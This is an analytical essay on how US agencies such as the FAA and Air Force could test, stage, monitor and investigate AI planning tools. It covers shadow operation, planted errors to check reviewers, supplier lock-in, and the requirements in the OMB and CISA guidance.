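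CISA prefers that operators send data out to an AI system instead of giving the system access to their own systems. A base could send its stock figures to the supply tool each morning, and the tool would return a proposed order for an officer to enter. An attacker who took over the tool could still propose a bad order but could not change the stock records. However, the figures might be several hours old, and entering orders by hand takes time and introduces typing errors. CISA also advises logging the AI's actions under its own identity so that investigators can tell them from a person's.

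### Keeping versions, suppliers and staff ready

Freezing the model's version protects against unannounced changes in its behaviour. When the agency accepts an update, it has to repeat its tests, and the supplier should not be able to see the test cases. Otherwise the supplier could train the model on them, and a good score might show only that the model had memorised the answers. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a companion memo, tells agencies to run independent evaluations on data they have chosen themselves and kept from the supplier.

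In the same memo, OMB encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one falls short. It also suggests asking suppliers for notice of new AI features. The FAA would then know if a numerical tool such as SMART was given a language model, which would make prompt injection possible.

Where applicable, OMB requires contracts to protect against dependence on one supplier. The protections can include portable data and models, help with the handover, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices. These terms make it possible to leave a supplier, but an agency needs a rehearsal to find out whether its staff can do it. Once a year, it could run a day's planning on its second supplier's model and count the hours until staff produce a usable plan. OMB's closeout steps begin when an agency decides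 not to extend a contract, but the agencies that lost Claude in February and March 2026 had no such warning.

Staff also need to practice working without any model. CISA shares Bainbridge's concern about fading manual skills. One day of manual planning a month would give up about 3% of the tool's annual benefit, a reasonable loss if it keeps the fallback usable. The agency should include some busy days, since managing a quiet day by hand is little evidence that staff could handle a summer thunderstorm.

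A good tool makes too few mistakes for anyone to measure how often reviewers catch them, so reviewers need a different test. If 0.1% of 5,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers see five errors, and catching three would be consistent with almost any level of care. The agency could plant 100 wrong recommendations, such as a route through closed airspace, over several months. If reviewers caught 60, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%.

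The software must withdraw each planted error after the review, whatever the reviewer decided, so that it never reaches an aircraft. Errors that staff invent may be easier to spot than the model's own, so the agency should reuse real mistakes from earlier tests. Reviewers are more likely to accept the practice if managers use the results to judge the process and not to discipline individuals.

### Admitting a planning tool in stages

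The following program shows how the FAA could introduce the Boston tool and later extend it nationwide. The thresholds are invented, and the FAA would have to set its own. It would publish them before the first stage so nobody could choose a favourable measure afterwards.

| Stage | What happens | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The tool plans 300 past days, including 60 with severe storms | The monitor blocks all 200 overloaded plans that testers insert |
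| Shadow operation | The tool runs on live data for 300 days with its output hidden | On no day would its plans have overloaded a sector |
| Trial at one center | Planners see its advice on 64 of 128 days, chosen at random | Average delay falls by two minutes, and overloads do not increase |
| Expansion | The tool goes to four centers, then 11, then 22, with two months at each step | Reviewers catch at least 60 of 100 planted errors at each step |
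| National use | Every center spends one day a month without the tool | Delays on those days are no worse than before the tool existed |

The replay has to use the data available on each day. It can include many more storms than a few months of live operation, but it will not reveal a data feed that drops out every afternoon. CISA similarly recommends testing first on test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in live operation.

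Shadow operation tests the live feeds. Testers have to simulate the traffic that each hidden plan would have produced, because the real flights followed other plans. The test counts days rather than recommendations because one storm can spoil many recommendations. Under the method used earlier, 300 days without an overload rule out a rate above about 1% of days. A single day with an overload would extend the stage to about 475 days.

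Neither of these stages shows whether the tool reduces delays, which is the purpose of the trial at one center. The number of days it needs depends on how much delays vary. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the usual approximation is

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where n is the number of days with the tool and also the number without it, δ is the improvement and σ is the standard deviation of daily delays. If delays per flight typically vary by eight minutes from day to day and the tool saves two, n is 256 and the trial lasts 512 days. Comparing days with similar weather could reduce the unexplained variation to four minutes. Then n is 64, and the trial takes 128 days.

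Expanding in steps leaves some centers without the system for comparison, and the planted errors test whether reviewers in each new group are paying attention. Reviewers who catch only half of all errors on average would have about a 3% chance of passing.

The FAA would also publish its rules for when to stop using the tool. For example, if a plan from the tool overloaded a sector, the affected center would return to the old method the same day until somebody had explained the event. After two such events in a month, the FAA would suspend the tool everywhere. A new version of the model would have to go through the replay again and run in shadow operation for 30 days while the old version stayed in use.

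The stages from shadow operation to the end of the expansion take about 20 months. If the FAA had begun shadow operation on 21 September 2026, when SMART started advising on real flights, it would have finished the expansion in May 2028, still ahead of its goal of having SMART fully in place by the end of 2028. SMART actually expanded nationally after only 50 days.

If the tool would save two minutes on each of 1,000 flights a day, 300 days of shadow operation would mean 10,000 hours of delay that could have been avoided. The FAA could reduce that delay by counting some of the replayed days towards the 300. Shortening the later stages would be harder to justify, because they test how people use the tool, which can't be learned from archived data.

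The Air Force could use the same outline for an airlift tool, but it would have to start from the beginning with different tests. It might measure how much cargo arrives by its required delivery date and replay the first weeks of past wars.

### Investigating failures

Even a careful program will miss some faults, so someone has to learn from the failures. The supplier and the agency each have reasons to blame the other, as L3Harris and the FAA did after the November outage, but an independent investigator can collect evidence from both.

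The Überlingen investigation shows what this can achieve. Under German law, its sole purpose was to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The BFU reconstructed the flights from cockpit recordings, flight data, TCAS memory, radio calls and radar. It found causes beyond the actions of the two crews and the controller. The Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while the other rested, and ICAO's rules had contributed to the confusion over TCAS.

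The investigators recommended changes before finishing their final report, which took almost two years. MiGFlug dates their recommendation on TCAS priority to 2003. An investigator of an AI failure would need equally good records, so the agency's contract should require the supplier to give the agency a copy of its logs.

Failures without casualties also need investigating. A supply forecast that leaves a base short of pumps for a week may not look like an accident, so it may be nobody's job to find out whether the model, the data or the officer was at fault.

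### What American civil agencies must do

The two OMB memos require or encourage many of these steps. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect safety, critical infrastructure or certain other interests. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for the safety-critical functions of traffic control systems.

Under OMB's memo, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the FAA's emphasis that people make the final decisions about SMART's advice does not settle whether SMART is high-impact. How heavily managers rely on the advice matters more. If they accept nearly all of it, officials would struggle to argue that it is not a principal basis for rerouting flights. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must explain the decision in writing, and the agency must publish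 a summary. If planning did not count as a safety-critical function, SMART would not be on the list and the memo would not clearly require an explanation.

| Step | OMB's position for high-impact AI or AI contracts |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required |
| Independent review | Required, but the reviewer comes from the same agency |
| Signed acceptance of the risk | Required |
| Continued monitoring and operator training | Required |
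| A fail-safe | Required when practicable |
| Return to an earlier version if an update fails | Encouraged |
| Criteria for ending use of the system | Recommended when practicable |
| Published criteria for expansion | Not among the minimum practices |
| A fallback with no shared model, supplier or hosting | Not among the minimum practices |

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. The FAA might have been able to claim this exemption for SMART at three Washington airports. A tool used at all 22 en route centers would be much harder to describe as limited in scale.

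The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary, as far as the law allows. If it has no waivers, it must say so publicly. These are useful checks, but the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

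Outsiders have little power to enforce these safeguards. OMB wrote that the memo on using AI creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a passenger or an airline could not rely on it in court. OMB can ask for an agency's records, and Congress can hold hearings or request an audit, as House Democrats did with SMART.

The purchasing memo covers contracts that agencies put out for bids from 30 September 2025, as well as later extensions of older contracts. The FAA awarded the SMART contract in June 2026. Even if the FAA had asked for bids before the September date, the memo would apply once the FAA used an option to extend the contract.

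Neither memo addresses the central risk of one system doing several jobs for different agencies. OMB tells agencies to share custom-built AI code and models across the government to save money, with exceptions for security and other reasons. None of its minimum practices requires an agency to find out who else depends on the same model, or what would happen if it failed for all of them at once.

### Military systems, voluntary advice and Europe

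Both memos exempt AI that is part of a national security system. According to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025), the Biden administration also exempted such AI from its memos and issued a separate memorandum on AI and national security in 2024.

The exemption may not cover all military logistics. Federal law defines national security systems to include those that are used for command and control of forces, handle classified information, or are critical to a military mission. The last category excludes routine business applications, including those for logistics. The OMB memos would therefore probably cover a tool that reorders office supplies, but not one that plans airlift in a war. A tool first used to manage peacetime stock could become exempt if it were later used for wartime planning, even if its code stayed the same.

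For exempt systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI and its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive deals with weapons, so it is poorly suited to software that orders fuel pumps. The Defense Department also does not have to publish the annual list of AI uses that OMB requires from civil agencies, so the public is less likely to learn which tools the armed forces use.

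CISA's guidance warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment). But the guidance is voluntary, and a flow-planning tool that only advises managers may not count as operational technology.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civil aviation, EASA's specifications based on the Act were still proposals in September 2026. A European government that bought one model for both air traffic and military airlift would therefore have to meet the Act's standards only for the civil use, if at all.

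An agency can use its contracts to require more than the rules do. CISA recommends asking suppliers for a list of their products' software components and for details of where their AI models run. If the FAA and the Air Force both required this information from Air Space Intelligence, each would see only its own list, so someone with access to both, such as OMB or congressional auditors, would have to compare them.
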